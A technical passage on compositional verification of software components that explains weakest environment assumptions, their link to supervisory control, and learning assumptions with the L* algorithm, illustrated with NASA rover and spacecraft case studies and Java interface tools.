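For the first property, the researchers expected the assumption to require that the environment hold the right mutex whenever it accesses the variable. The generated assumption was weaker because it also encoded facts about the values that a read can return. While the environment holds the mutex, nothing else changes the variable, so if the environment writes x and then reads the variable, it must get x back. Reading any other value is a separate action in the LTS that never occurs in the composed system, so it leads to the sink state, after which the assumption allows anything. An environment that accesses the variable without the mutex after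 such an impossible read therefore satisfies the generated assumption but violates the expected one. The two assumptions differ only on runs that cannot happen, but readers of a weakest assumption still have to separate its requirements on the environment from the facts it encodes about the component.

For the second property, the assumption was that the environment acquires a mutex before reading the variable and holds it until after clearing the variable. The design model of Executive satisfied this assumption, so the suspected error was not in the design. The developers also found it useful to see which part of the property each module was responsible for.

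### An error in a spacecraft controller

The rover analyses found no errors. *Component Verification with Automatically Generated Assumptions* (Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer, 2005) added a case, the Remote Agent, in which the assumption exposed one. The Remote Agent was a control system that flew on NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft. Its tasks depend on sensors having certain values. A lock table records the value each task needs and an "achieved" bit that shows whether the sensor has reached it. A component called the Daemon compares the table with the actual values and interrupts the affected tasks when an achieved value no longer holds.

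The property required the system to interrupt tasks whenever such an inconsistency affects them. With the Daemon as the component, the algorithm produced an 11-state assumption that the achieved bit is set for as long as a task performs its main operation. The rest of the system violated this assumption because one task brings a sensor to the correct value and sets the bit in two separate steps. Between the steps, a second task can read the correct value and start. If a fault then changes the sensor, the Daemon detects the difference but does not interrupt any task, because the bit is unset.

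NASA researchers had already found this error by model checking before the flight, so this case tests the method on a known error. Checking the assumption explored 2,142 states before finding the violation, compared with 6,240 for a search of the whole system. Giannakopoulou and colleagues expected larger savings for components that are bigger than the Daemon but still have small interfaces.

### Assumptions that block the component

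A safety assumption does not require the environment to do anything. In the mutex example, an environment that acquires the mutex and never releases it satisfies A but prevents Writer from ever writing. Other environments that satisfy A let Writer write, but for some components, no environment that satisfies the assumption lets them work.

In an example from the 2005 paper, a component performs action a and then waits for action b, while the property allows b only as the first action. The weakest assumption must therefore forbid b after a, so the component gets stuck after a in every environment that satisfies the assumption. The theorem still holds, since a stuck component violates no safety property, but the result is of little use to an engineer. The assumption for the Daemon had the same defect. After a task had started and the Daemon had found a mismatch with the bit unset, all its further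 actions led to the sink state, so in practice it would have stopped.

The 2005 paper changes the construction to avoid this. In step 2, the algorithm also looks for states from which M can take no further part in any interaction. It ignores transitions that lead directly to π in this search, because the assumption will remove them. It treats the states it finds as errors, propagates them backwards, and repeats until nothing changes. Actions that belong only to the environment do not count as activity, since the environment can keep performing them while M waits forever. The algorithm repeats the procedure after determinisation, which can uncover further stuck states.

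This removes assumptions under which M is certain to get stuck. It does not ensure that any particular environment lets M proceed, which would be a liveness requirement. A blocking assumption can also help an engineer find faults in M. If the environment has to hold a lock forever to keep M safe, M itself is probably faulty.

### Cost

Determinisation takes the most computation, because an LTS with n states has 2^n sets of states, and in the worst case the assumption needs a number of states exponential in n. Suppose, for example, that a component receives bits from its environment and may silently start a countdown after any 1. An error occurs if the environment sends *stop* exactly n − 1 bits after that 1. The environment cannot observe whether a countdown is running, so it must not send *stop* when the nth most recent bit was a 1. A deterministic assumption therefore has to record the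 last n bits, which takes 2^n states (more than a million for n = 20), although the component needs only about n.

Giannakopoulou and colleagues doubted that this would happen often. In the rover study, error propagation removed almost all the nondeterminism, and in the second analysis determinisation reduced the number of states from 7 to 6. Any set that contains π also becomes a dead end, so the construction explores nothing beyond it. However, two analyses of one component are limited evidence, and both started from small design models.

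The composition in step 1 can also be too large. A component on its own may reach many states that it would never reach in the real system, because nothing restricts its inputs. This is especially a problem when components communicate by leaving messages in each other's mailboxes without waiting for a reply. Abbasi, Ghassemi and Khosravi (2017), in *Verification of Asynchronous Systems with an Unspecified Component*, observe that the direct construction may then produce a huge state space or not finish. They first replace the missing component with a stub built from a list of the replies the component may send to each message. In two case studies, this gave smaller assumptions in less time than the direct construction, but the result covers only components that keep to the list.

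The 2002 algorithm produces no usable assumption until its last step, so it returns nothing if memory runs out. In *Assume-guarantee Verification of Source Code with Design-Level Assumptions*, Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Cobleigh give this as the reason for their incremental alternative, which learns a series of approximate assumptions. The next section describes that alternative.

### The construction as a game

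We can also view the construction as a game in which the component tries to reach π and the environment tries to prevent this. The component moves by taking τ steps, and the environment moves by offering or withholding visible actions. Step 2 removes the states from which the environment has already lost, which begins the computation of those from which it can still win. The final set of safe positions is a greatest fixed point, like the weakest liberal precondition of a loop. Step 3 accounts for the fact that the environment cannot observe the component's state.

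A strategy for the environment is winning if it never lets the component reach π. The assumption allows every move that keeps the environment safe, so it contains all the winning strategies.

Control engineers had studied a closely related problem since the 1980s. Ramadge and Wonham survey their theory of supervisory control in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*. In this theory, a machine or process, called the plant, generates events, and a supervisor restricts them so that the plant meets a specification. The supervisor can disable some events, called controllable events, but cannot force the plant to perform any.

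*Supervisory control and reactive synthesis* (Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a coffee machine. After a customer presses the button, the machine can grind and brew any number of times before it pours. The specification allows two recipes, either one grind followed by two brews or two grinds followed by three brews. The supervisor disables brewing until the machine has ground some beans, and disables grinding once brewing has begun. After the first grind it leaves both actions enabled, so that either recipe remains possible. It cannot disable the button press, which is an uncontrollable event.

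A good supervisor disables as little as possible, just as a weakest assumption restricts the environment as little as possible. In supervisory control theory, M is the plant, P is the specification, the environment is the supervisor, and A describes the least restrictive supervisor. Visible actions are controllable, and τ steps are uncontrollable. In *On the supremal controllable sublanguage of a given language*, Wonham and Ramadge (1984) also characterise the least restrictive solution as a greatest fixed point. For finite automata, they compute it by starting with everything the specification allows and removing behaviour until nothing changes.

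Control engineers want a supervisor they can install, while the weakest assumption is a condition for checking environments that already exist or that somebody else will build. Supervisory control theory also handles stuck components more strictly. It marks certain states as completed tasks, such as the coffee machine being ready for the next customer, and requires that every run can be extended to one of them. This also excludes systems that keep moving but can never complete a task.

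When a supervisor cannot observe all events, a least restrictive one does not always exist, because two safe supervisors cannot always be combined into a more permissive one that is also safe. The weakest assumption does not have this problem because the environment can observe every action that it can refuse.

In real systems, however, there may be visible actions that no component can refuse. Suppose that the environment of Writer and Mutex contains an unstoppable device that writes to the shared variable at unpredictable times. E.enterCS is then uncontrollable. To account for this, the algorithm would have to propagate errors backwards over E.enterCS as well as over τ. State 0 would become π, which would mean that no environment with such a device is safe. The 2002 algorithm does not distinguish controllable from uncontrollable visible actions, so it still returns the assumption above.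 The device violates that assumption, so the engineer finds the error when checking the actual environment in premise 2.

Premise 2 gives no such protection if the environment model is wrong about what the environment can refuse. If M sends a signal that the real environment always receives, but the model sometimes makes M wait, both premises can hold while the real system violates P. To rule this out, the engineer has to give the model a transition for that signal in every state.

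## Learning an assumption with L* when both components are known

The automaton construction uses only M1 and P, and it returns nothing until it has computed all of A_w. When a model of M2 is also available, the full A_w may not be needed. Any assumption that satisfies both premises of the two-premise rule proves the system correct, and it may be much smaller than A_w. In *Learning Assumptions for Compositional Verification*, Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu (2003) search for such an assumption with a learning algorithm called L*. L* proposes an assumption, a model checker tests it against the two premises, and a counterexample from a failed test leads to the next proposal.

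### How L* works

L* learns an unknown regular language U, meaning a set of sequences that some finite automaton accepts. Dana Angluin published the algorithm in 1987, and Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire improved it in 1993. L* has no direct access to U. It depends on a "teacher", which can be any program or person able to answer two kinds of question. Angluin defines them as follows:

- A membership query asks whether a given sequence is in U.
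- An equivalence query asks whether U is exactly the language of a given automaton. If it is not, the teacher has to supply a counterexample, a sequence that is in one of the two languages but not in the other.

The automaton in an equivalence query is also known as a conjecture.

L* relies on the fact that two sequences lead to the same state of the smallest deterministic automaton for U exactly when, whatever continuation we append to both, either both results are in U or neither is. L* cannot try every continuation, so it keeps a short list of them and treats two sequences as equivalent until a continuation on the list gives one result in U and one outside it.

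It records the answers in an observation table. The columns are the continuations tried so far, a set of suffixes called E. The rows are prefixes. Some of these form a set S, whose members stand for the states found so far, and the others extend a member of S by one action. The entry in row s and column e records whether s followed by e is in U. At the start, S and E contain only the empty sequence, λ. L* then repeats four steps:

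1. Fill in the table with membership queries.
2. Check whether the table is closed, meaning that for every s in S and every action a, the row for sa equals the row of some member of S. If one does not, sa leads to a state that S does not represent yet, so add sa to S and return to step 1.
3. Build a conjecture with one state for each member of S. The initial state is λ, and a state is accepting if its sequence is in U. Action a leads from s to the member of S that has the same row as sa.
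4. Submit the conjecture to the teacher. If it is wrong, extract a new suffix from the counterexample, add it to E and return to step 1.

To find the new suffix in step 4, L* cuts the counterexample c after its first i actions, which gives a beginning p and a remainder r. The state that the conjecture reaches after p has a representative s in S, and L* asks the teacher whether s followed by r is in U. If i = 0, then s is λ and the question is whether c itself is in U. If i is the full length of c, then r is empty and the answer matches whether the conjecture accepts c. These two answers differ because c is a counterexample, so the answer must change between some cut and the next.

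L* finds such a place by binary search. It repeatedly tests the middle cut and keeps the half whose two ends get different answers, until those ends are neighbouring cuts. Let a be the action between them, e the rest of c after a, and s and s′ the representatives before and after a. The table had given sa and s′ the same row, but the teacher gives different answers for sa followed by e and s′ followed by e. Once e is added as a column, the row for sa no longer matches any row in S, so the next conjecture has at least one more state.

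The bounds on the number of queries and conjectures depend on the number of states n in the smallest deterministic automaton for U, the number of actions k in the alphabet, and the length m of the longest counterexample. Every wrong conjecture has fewer than n states and each conjecture is larger than the last, so L* makes at most n − 1 wrong conjectures. It makes O(kn² + n log m) membership queries. The first term comes from filling the table, which has at most kn + 1 rows and n columns. The second comes from running one binary search for each wrong conjecture.

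The binary search is Rivest and Schapire's improvement. Angluin's original version added the counterexample and all its prefixes to S, creating up to m new rows each time. The difference matters here because model checkers sometimes return long counterexamples.

### A model checker as the teacher

The method of Cobleigh and colleagues learns the language L(A_w) over the full interface alphabet Σ = (αM1 ∪ αP) ∩ αM2. A_w has not been computed yet, but a model checker can answer questions about it.

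For a membership query about a sequence t, the teacher builds a small LTS that performs the actions of t in order and then stops. Its alphabet is Σ, so it refuses every other action in Σ. The teacher uses this LTS as the assumption and checks ⟨t⟩ M1 ⟨P⟩. The answer is correct because, by the definition of A_w, M1 satisfies P in this environment if and only if the LTS satisfies A_w, which means that t is in L(A_w). In practice, the tool simulates t on M1 and P instead of running a full model check.

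If t is unsafe, so is every extension of t, and the teacher can answer queries about those extensions without simulation. For the same reason, a conjecture has at most one rejecting state, and that state leads only to itself. Deleting that state turns the i-th conjecture into a safety LTS, A_i, that can serve as an assumption.

Equivalence queries are harder, because the teacher has no copy of A_w to compare with A_i. It uses two checks, called oracles, and an analysis of the result:

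1. Oracle 1 checks premise 1, ⟨A_i⟩ M1 ⟨P⟩. If the check fails, the model checker returns a run that A_i allows and in which M1 violates P. Restricted to Σ, this run is a sequence in L(A_i) but not in L(A_w). The assumption is too weak here, and L* receives the sequence as a counterexample.
2. If premise 1 holds, Oracle 2 checks premise 2, ⟨true⟩ M2 ⟨A_i⟩. If this holds as well, the rule proves that M1 || M2 satisfies P, and the procedure stops.
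3. If premise 2 fails, the model checker returns a trace t of M2 that A_i forbids. The teacher then makes a membership query about t↾Σ. If M1 is safe, A_i is too strong, and L* receives t↾Σ as a counterexample. If M1 violates P, so does M1 || M2, and the procedure stops.

The last step removes the ambiguity in a failed premise 2 that the first section described. The strict rotation of *send*, *output* and *ack* rejected Output′ for a harmless trace, and nothing in the failed check revealed that the trace was harmless. Simulating the trace on M1 settles the matter. If the violation is real, the tool merges the trace of M2 with the violating run of M1, performing the common actions together and interleaving the others. This gives the engineer a run of the whole system that breaks P. (The merge depends on Σ being the full interface, which a later section relaxes.)

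In terms of languages, Oracle 1 checks whether L(A_i) is contained in L(A_w), and Oracle 2 checks whether L(A_i) contains every trace of M2 restricted to Σ. The teacher accepts any assumption that passes both checks, so L(A_i) need not equal L(A_w).

### Why the procedure terminates

Cobleigh et al. prove that the procedure always stops with the right answer. It reports success only when both premises hold, and the rule is sound, so P holds. It reports a violation only when it has a trace of M2 that leads M1 to violate P.

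The procedure terminates because each iteration that does not end it gives L* a sequence on which A_i and A_w disagree, which is a counterexample to the conjecture A_i. L* can make at most n − 1 wrong conjectures, where n is now the number of states in the smallest automaton for L(A_w), counting its rejecting state. If the procedure has not stopped by then, the next conjecture is A_w itself. Oracle 1 accepts A_w because it satisfies premise 1. If Oracle 2 also accepts it, the procedure stops. Otherwise, M2 has a trace that A_w forbids. Such a trace leads M1 to violate P, so the analysis finds a real violation and the procedure stops.

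The proof requires A_w to be a finite automaton, which the 2002 construction guarantees for safety properties of finite LTSs. However, the bound is useful only when n is small. For the countdown component of the previous section, the number of states in A_w is exponential in the component's size, and L* may have to learn many of them before it stops.

### The channel with Output

The channel from the first section illustrates the procedure. M1 is Input, M2 is Output, P is the property Order (inputs and outputs alternate, starting with an input), and Σ is {*send*, *output*, *ack*}. In the tables below, "safe" means that the prefix followed by the suffix is in L(A_w).

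L* first asks about λ and the three single actions. The sequence ⟨send⟩ is safe. So is ⟨ack⟩, because Input is not waiting for an acknowledgement at the start and refuses it. But ⟨output⟩ is unsafe, since it can occur before any input. No member of S has an "unsafe" row yet, so L* adds ⟨output⟩ to S, along with rows for its three extensions:

| Prefix | In S? | Followed by λ |
|---|---|---|
| λ | yes | safe |
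| output | yes | unsafe |
| send | no | safe |
| ack | no | safe |
| output, ack | no | unsafe |
| output, output | no | unsafe |
| output, send | no | unsafe |

The table is now closed. The rows for ⟨send⟩ and ⟨ack⟩ equal the row for λ, so both actions lead from the initial state back to itself, while *output* leads to the rejecting state. Removing the rejecting state gives the assumption A1, which has a single state and allows any number of *send* and *ack* actions but no *output*.

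Oracle 1 rejects A1 with the run ⟨input, send, ack, input⟩, in which Input receives an acknowledgement for data that nobody has delivered and then accepts more. Restricted to Σ, this run is ⟨send, ack⟩, which is unsafe. After *send*, A1 is still in its initial state, which λ represents, so L* next queries ⟨ack⟩ alone, which is safe. Because the two answers differ, L* adds ⟨ack⟩ as a new suffix.

In the new column, ⟨send⟩ no longer looks like λ. An *ack* is harmless at the start but not after a *send*. L* adds ⟨send⟩ to S and fills in the rest:

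| Prefix | In S? | Followed by λ | Followed by ack |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ | yes | safe | safe |
| output | yes | unsafe | unsafe |
| send | yes | safe | unsafe |
| ack | no | safe | safe |
| output, then any action | no | unsafe | unsafe |
| send, ack | no | unsafe | unsafe |
| send, output | no | safe | safe |
| send, send | no | safe | safe |

The trace ⟨send, send, ack⟩ in the last row counts as safe even though it also contains an acknowledgement with no output before it. Input cannot perform the second *send*, so the environment never reaches the *ack*.

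This table is closed too, and gives the assumption A2:

| State | Allowed actions |
|---|---|
| 0 (initial) | send to 1; ack to 0 |
| 1 | output to 0; send to 0 |

Oracle 1 accepts A2 because, once Input has sent its data, A2 allows an *ack* only after an *output*, and a second *output* only after another *send*. Oracle 2 also accepts A2, because Output's cycle of *send*, *output*, *ack* takes A2 from state 0 to state 1 and back. The system therefore satisfies Order, and L* needed two conjectures.

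An engineer would probably not write A2. It treats two sends in a row as a return to the start, because no suffix in the table distinguishes the two situations. But it has only two states, while the strict rotation of the first section has three. L* could not have proposed the strict rotation, because every conjecture agrees with the table, and the table lists an initial *ack* as safe.

### The same channel with Output′

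Output′ is a variant of Output that accepts further *send* actions before it delivers. When Output′ replaces Output, the procedure runs exactly as before until Oracle 2 checks A2. This time premise 2 fails, with the trace ⟨send, send, output⟩. After two sends A2 is back in state 0, where it forbids an *output*. The teacher simulates the trace on Input and finds no violation, because Input refuses the second *send*. A2 is therefore too strong, and L* receives the trace as a counterexample.

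The search for a suffix now finds ⟨output⟩, which is unsafe at the start but safe after two sends. The new column also separates ⟨ack⟩ from λ, because Input cannot perform an initial *ack* and so every trace that starts with one is safe. This gives a third state, a sink like θ in the automaton construction. In the new assumption, A3, both an initial *ack* and a second *send* lead to it.

But A3 has a fault that A2 did not have. It treats the state after ⟨send, output⟩ as the initial state, so the *ack* that completes a normal exchange also leads to the sink state. A3 then allows ⟨send, output, ack, output⟩, in which the environment delivers something before Input has accepted any new data. Oracle 1 rejects A3, and this trace supplies the suffix ⟨ack, output⟩. With that suffix added as a column, L* can distinguish the state after ⟨send, output⟩ from the initial state.

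The next assumption, A4, is the weakest assumption A_w. It has the three states of the normal exchange and the sink state:

| State | Allowed actions |
|---|---|
| 0 (initial) | send to 1; ack to the sink |
| 1 | output to 2; send to the sink |
| 2 | ack to 0; send to the sink |
| Sink | every action, back to the sink |

Both oracles accept A4, so Input || Output′ satisfies Order. A4 has five states, including its rejecting state, so the bound allows four wrong conjectures. L* made three because its first table already contained two states. The final table has 16 rows and 4 columns.

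### Sufficient assumptions and weakest assumptions

The run with Output stopped at A2, well before reaching A_w. This is typical, since the procedure stops as soon as it can decide whether the system satisfies P. Stopping early helps an engineer who only wants to verify one system, because a small assumption is quicker to find and check. But A2 is less useful than A_w for judging other environments. Any environment that satisfies A2 is safe for Input, but one that violates A2 may or may not be, as Output′ shows. To screen replacements for M2, an engineer needs A_w or has to run the procedure again for each candidate. L* can also learn A_w without a model of M2, using a different check in place of Oracle 2, as the next section describes.

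One might expect each conjecture to be closer to A_w than the one before. Păsăreanu and colleagues point out that this holds only for the number of states. The conjectures always grow in size, but a larger automaton does not have to allow more traces. The four assumptions for the channel show this:

| Assumption | States | Unsafe trace that it allows | Safe trace that it forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
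| A1 | 1 | send, ack | send, output |
| A2 | 2 | none | send, send, output |
| A3 | 3 | send, output, ack, output | send, output, send, ack |
| A4 | 4 | none | none |

A1 and A2 are not comparable, since each allows a trace that the other forbids. A3 allows everything that A2 allows, but this makes it too weak, so A4 has to forbid some of what A3 allows.

Cobleigh et al. describe their procedure as an "any time" method. If memory runs out, the latest conjecture still gives a rough idea of what M1 needs from its environment, but it may be unsafe to rely on. If the run with Output′ had stopped at A3, the latest conjecture would have been an assumption under which Input can violate Order. A2, though earlier and smaller, is sufficient because it had passed Oracle 1. The assumption to keep from an interrupted run is therefore the last one that passed Oracle 1, if there is one.

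### The Mars rover again

Cobleigh and colleagues tried the procedure on the K9 rover executive, with the design models of ExecCondChecker as M1 and Executive as M2. The property was that ExecCondChecker must not read a certain shared variable that Executive has read but not yet cleared. L* made four conjectures:

| Check | States in the assumption | States explored | Transitions explored | Result |
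|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iteration 1, Oracle 1 | 1 | 5 | 24 | too weak |
| Iteration 2, Oracle 1 | 2 | 268 | 1,408 | too weak |
| Iteration 3, Oracle 1 | 3 | 235 | 1,209 | too weak |
| Iteration 4, Oracle 1 | 5 | 464 | 2,500 | premise 1 holds |
| Iteration 4, Oracle 2 | 5 | 32 | 197 | premise 2 fails |

Simulating the last counterexample on ExecCondChecker led to the error state, so the violation was real and the property was false.

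The largest single search during learning covered 464 states and 2,500 transitions, while checking the whole system directly took 3,630 states and 34,653 transitions. The largest search determines how much memory a model checker needs, and learning reduced it to about an eighth of the states and a fourteenth of the transitions. But learning took 8.639 seconds, sixteen times as long as the 0.535 seconds for the direct check.

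Cobleigh et al. attribute the extra time to the repeated learning of assumptions. The five searches in the table explored only 1,004 states in total, fewer than the direct check, so most of the time probably went into membership queries and other overhead. Cobleigh et al. expected the memory saved to outweigh the extra time, which is reasonable for a system too large to check directly. This system was small enough to check in half a second, and a single run on it is little evidence of how time or memory use grows. A later section reports larger experiments.

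### A conflict between the rover papers

The 2003 run found the property false of the design, which seems to conflict with an earlier result. In 2002, Giannakopoulou and colleagues reported that the design model of Executive satisfied the weakest assumption, A_w, for what reads as the same property. By the definition of A_w, the property should then be true of the design.

A 2004 paper by Giannakopoulou and colleagues describes the error. They name the variable savedWakeUpStruct and again generate a weakest assumption. As in 2002, the assumption requires Executive to hold a mutex, here called *exec*, from before it reads the variable until it has cleared it. This time Executive violates the assumption, because it sometimes reads the variable, decides that it points to an irrelevant condition, and then waits for a signal without clearing it. Waiting automatically releases *exec*, so ExecCondChecker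 can read the old value. The fix was a statement in Executive that clears the variable before checking whether the condition is relevant.

Neither the 2003 nor the 2004 paper mentions that the 2002 analysis reached the opposite conclusion. The longer 2005 version of the 2002 paper, by Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer, does not resolve the conflict either. It names the same variable, savedWakeUpStruct, and still reports that Executive satisfied the assumption.

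The most likely explanation is that the papers analysed different versions of the design. According to the 2004 paper, the researchers checked several versions of the software while its developers were still working on it. Or an early model may have left out the fact that a wait releases the mutex, in which case the same design would have passed. Both explanations are guesses. The 2002 result had given the developers confidence in their design and code, but at least one version of each contained the error. The 2004 team found it in the design and in a Java translation of the rover software.

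Checking the Java code also showed that the generated assumption was incomplete. After the team corrected the error, a direct check showed that the two components together satisfied the property, but ExecCondChecker alone still violated it under the assumption from the design model. On the developer's advice, the design model had included the condition that Executive accesses the variable only while it holds *exec*, so the generated assumption did not repeat it. When the team added this condition as a second assumption, premise 1 held for the code, and Executive satisfied both assumptions.

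## Learning the weakest assumption when the environment is unknown

M2 is often unknown. A library developer, for example, does not know which programs will call the library. Without a model of M2, Oracle 2 has nothing to check, so L* cannot stop early at an assumption such as A2. It has to learn A_w itself, and the teacher needs another way to recognise A_w.

Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu (2013), in *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification*, split this task into two checks on a conjecture A:

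- Safety: M satisfies P in every environment that satisfies A, so A excludes every trace that can lead to a violation.
- Permissiveness: every environment in which M satisfies P also satisfies A, so A excludes nothing else.

In work on libraries, an "interface" is an assumption about the calling program, or client. Henzinger, Jhala and Majumdar (2005), in *Permissive Interfaces*, call an interface "full" if it is safe and permissive, which means that a client causes no errors in the library if and only if it follows the interface.

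### Why permissiveness is harder to check

Oracle 1 checks safety and does not need M2. A model checker can refute safety by finding just one run that A allows and that ends in π. To refute permissiveness, it must find a trace that A forbids and that does not lead to π in any run of M that produces it.

If M is deterministic, each trace has only one run and the difference disappears. The model checker can then compose M || P_err with the error LTS of A and search for a state in which A has reached its error state but M || P_err has not. Hidden actions make this search unreliable. In the channel example, the weakest assumption forbids the environment from starting with *output*, because Input may not have accepted any data yet. The search finds the harmless run ⟨input, output⟩, which makes the assumption look too strict, but the environment observes only ⟨output⟩, which a harmful run can also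 produce. Visible actions that can lead to several states cause the same false alarms.

Determinising M first makes the search reliable but can take exponential time. An exact polynomial-time method is unlikely to exist, because the permissiveness check is NP-hard, as Alur, Černý and colleagues (2005) state in *Synthesis of Interface Specifications for Java Classes*. Membership queries and safety checks take polynomial time in the number of states. The paper omits the hardness proof, a reduction from 3-SAT, which is the problem of finding truth values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z".

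One can reconstruct the idea with a component that silently picks one clause of a 3-SAT formula, reads a truth value for each variable from its environment, and goes to π if the values make its clause false. A complete sequence of values is safe only if it satisfies every clause, because the component may have picked any of them. An assumption that forbids the environment from supplying the last value is permissive exactly when no truth values satisfy all the clauses, so a procedure that checks permissiveness can also solve 3-SAT.

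### Testing up to a bound

One way to avoid the problem is to replace the permissiveness check with a finite set of membership queries. Ali, Sun and Zhao (2019), in *Model Learning*, describe this approach for black-box systems, where a conformance testing tool compares the conjecture with the system on chosen sequences. Finitely many tests cannot show that the conjecture is correct unless we assume a bound on the number of states in the true automaton.

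The W-method, which Tsun Chow published in 1978, shows how the bound enters. Every test has three parts:

1. a prefix that leads to a state of the conjecture, or across one of its transitions;
2. any sequence of at most d actions;
3. a suffix from a set W that can tell any two states of the conjecture apart.

If the conjecture has n states, the true automaton has at most n + d, and the two agree on every test, then the conjecture is correct.

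The rows and columns of the L* table already supply suitable prefixes and suffixes, so with d = 0 the tests are the entries of the table and add no new information. The assumption A2 for the channel has three states, counting its rejecting state, so if we wrongly assumed that A_w has at most three states, we would accept A2 as the weakest assumption.

With d = 1, the tests include ⟨ack, output⟩. A2 forbids this trace, but it is safe because Input refuses the initial *ack*. L* receives the trace as a counterexample and proposes A3. Oracle 1 then rejects A3, as it did in the run with Output′, and L* arrives at A4, which is A_w. This run did not need a model of Output′. But to confirm that A4 is the weakest assumption, we must either know that A_w has at most five states or run longer tests.

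The number of middle parts grows as k^d for an alphabet of k actions. With 10 actions and d = 6 there are more than a million, and each must be combined with every prefix and every suffix.

A model of M gives us only a loose bound on the number of states in A_w. If M || P_err has s states other than π, the subset construction produces at most 2^s + 1 states. For Writer and Mutex, s is 7, so the bound is 129, although A_w has only five states. Because A_w has four actions, testing a five-state conjecture up to that bound would take more than 10^74 middle parts, so in practice we guess a bound instead.

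When M1 is available as a model, a guess that is too low may make the assumption too strict, but the assumption is still sufficient because Oracle 1 checks safety exactly. If M1 is a black box, safety also depends on the guess. Membership queries also become unreliable if the black box is nondeterministic, since one harmless run of a sequence does not rule out a harmful one.

### Interfaces for Java classes

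Alur and colleagues built JIST, a tool that learns how to call a Java class without raising a particular exception. Java's Signature class, for example, requires a call to `initSign` before `sign` and a call to `initVerify` before `verify`. Each symbol in the interface alphabet pairs a method with its return value, so which methods the client may call next can depend on the result of the previous call.

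JIST first simplifies the class by predicate abstraction, which replaces the variables with the truth values of a few chosen conditions, called predicates, such as "x = 0". The abstract class can do everything the real one can, and possibly more, so an interface that is safe for the abstract class is safe for the real one. But the lost detail makes the abstract class nondeterministic even where the Java code is deterministic, so permissiveness is again hard to check.

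JIST deals with this check in three stages:

1. It asks a model checker whether the first forbidden call can raise the exception from every state the class might be in. If so, the interface is permissive. This condition is stronger than necessary, since one bad state would justify forbidding the call.
2. If the condition fails, the model checker returns a call sequence with at least one harmless run. A membership query determines whether all its runs are harmless. If they are, L* receives the sequence as a counterexample.
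3. Otherwise, JIST tries every sequence of two further calls from each state of the interface. If none is both safe and forbidden, JIST stops and reports that its interface may not be the most permissive.

An interface from the third stage is still "maximal", meaning that any safe interface that allows more must have more states. This guarantee is weak because a very small interface can be maximal and still forbid useful methods.

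Alur and colleagues tested JIST on four library classes, using a PC with a 1 GHz processor:

| Class | Predicates | Membership queries | Seconds | Confirmed as most permissive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | 3 | 83 | 10.3 | yes |
| ServerTableEntry | 5 | 53 | 9.2 | yes |
| ListItr | 1 | 35 | 5.2 | no |
| ListItr | 2 | 288 | 83.4 | yes |
| ListItr | 3 | 288 | 101.8 | yes |
| PipedOutputStream | 1 | 64 | 6.0 | no |

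The two unconfirmed interfaces also turned out to be the most permissive. Yet the ListItr interface with one predicate was nearly useless. ListItr moves through a list, and its methods `remove` and `set` raise an exception unless there is a last accessed element to change. The variable lastRet holds that element's position, or −1 if there is none. With "lastRet = −1" as the only predicate, the interface never allowed `remove` or `set`.

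The method `next` sets lastRet to the value of another variable, cursor. The abstract class did not track cursor, so in the abstraction lastRet could still be −1 after a successful `next`. When Alur and colleagues added the predicate "cursor = −1", the new interface allowed `remove` and `set` after a successful `next` or `previous`. Each interface was the most permissive for its own abstraction, but the first was far from the most permissive for the Java class. Adding a third, irrelevant predicate only made the tool slower.

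An earlier tool by Whaley and colleagues produced an interface for ListItr that allowed `remove` after any call to `previous`. This is unsafe, because `previous` can fail at the start of the list. JIST avoids the mistake because its alphabet includes return values.

In JIST, the user has to notice that an interface is too strict and supply better predicates. In the same year, Henzinger and colleagues presented an algorithm that refines the interface automatically until it is full. They implemented the algorithm on top of BLAST, a model checker for C programs. The interface it produces is a graph whose edges are library calls and whose nodes carry predicates about the library's internal state.

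### Abstractions from both sides

A class with unbounded variables has infinitely many states, and there may be no finite automaton that can express its weakest assumption. For example, suppose a buffer of unlimited size raises an exception when a client tries to remove an item while the buffer is empty. The weakest assumption is that the client never removes more items than it has added. A finite automaton cannot express this because it cannot count without limit.

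If a finite weakest assumption does exist, two abstractions together can identify it. Singh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu (2010), in *Learning Component Interfaces with May and Must Abstractions*, introduced the method, and Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu explain it in their 2013 paper. Both abstractions group the concrete states of M by the predicates that hold in them, but they differ in their transitions:

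- The may abstraction has a transition from one group to another if at least one state in the first group has a transition to the second. It includes all behaviour of M and possibly some that M does not have.
- The must abstraction has the transition only if every state in the first group has one. All its behaviour is real, but some of M's behaviour may be missing.

If A is safe for the may abstraction and permissive for the must abstraction, then A is both safe and permissive for M. Every trace that leads M to an error also leads the may abstraction to one, so A excludes it. Every trace that A excludes leads the must abstraction, and therefore M, to an error.

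A small sender from the 2013 paper shows the problem with using the may abstraction alone. The sender reads a number, divides it by 5, and stores the remainder in x. It sends an "invalid" message if x > 5 and a "valid" one otherwise. The remainder is at most 4, so it never sends an invalid message. With only the predicates x = 0 and x > 0, however, the may abstraction cannot exclude x = 7. A learner would conclude that the environment must not accept invalid messages, and would wrongly reject a receiver that handles both kinds. Running the trace with the invalid message on the real sender reveals the mistake, and adding the predicates x > 5 and x ≤ 5 removes it.

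The tool can find such predicates by computing weakest preconditions backwards along the false trace. During interface learning, it refines the must abstraction in a similar way. If A forbids a trace that is harmless in the must abstraction, the tool runs the trace on M. If M reaches an error, the must abstraction was too coarse. If not, A was too strict, and the tool gives L* the trace as a counterexample.

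The permissiveness check avoids determinisation only if M is deterministic as seen from outside, which makes the must abstraction deterministic too. Refinement may also continue forever. Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu argue that the related verification method, in which M2 is known, terminates if each component's states fall into finitely many classes whose members behave alike. That method needs only may abstractions, because M2 determines which traces the assumption has to allow.

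### Method parameters and limited depth

The methods above treat a call as a single action, but whether a call is safe often depends on its arguments. If `set(i)` fails unless i is between 0 and 9, allowing every call to `set` is unsafe and forbidding them all is too strict. *Symbolic Learning of Component Interfaces* (Giannakopoulou, Rakamarić and Raman, 2012) presents PSYCO, a technique whose interfaces attach parameter constraints to each method call. PSYCO needs the component's code, which it runs with symbols in place of concrete arguments to find which conditions on the arguments lead to each outcome. *Releasing the PSYCO* (Mues, Howar and colleagues, 2016) describes a version for Java that combines this symbolic execution with automata learning.

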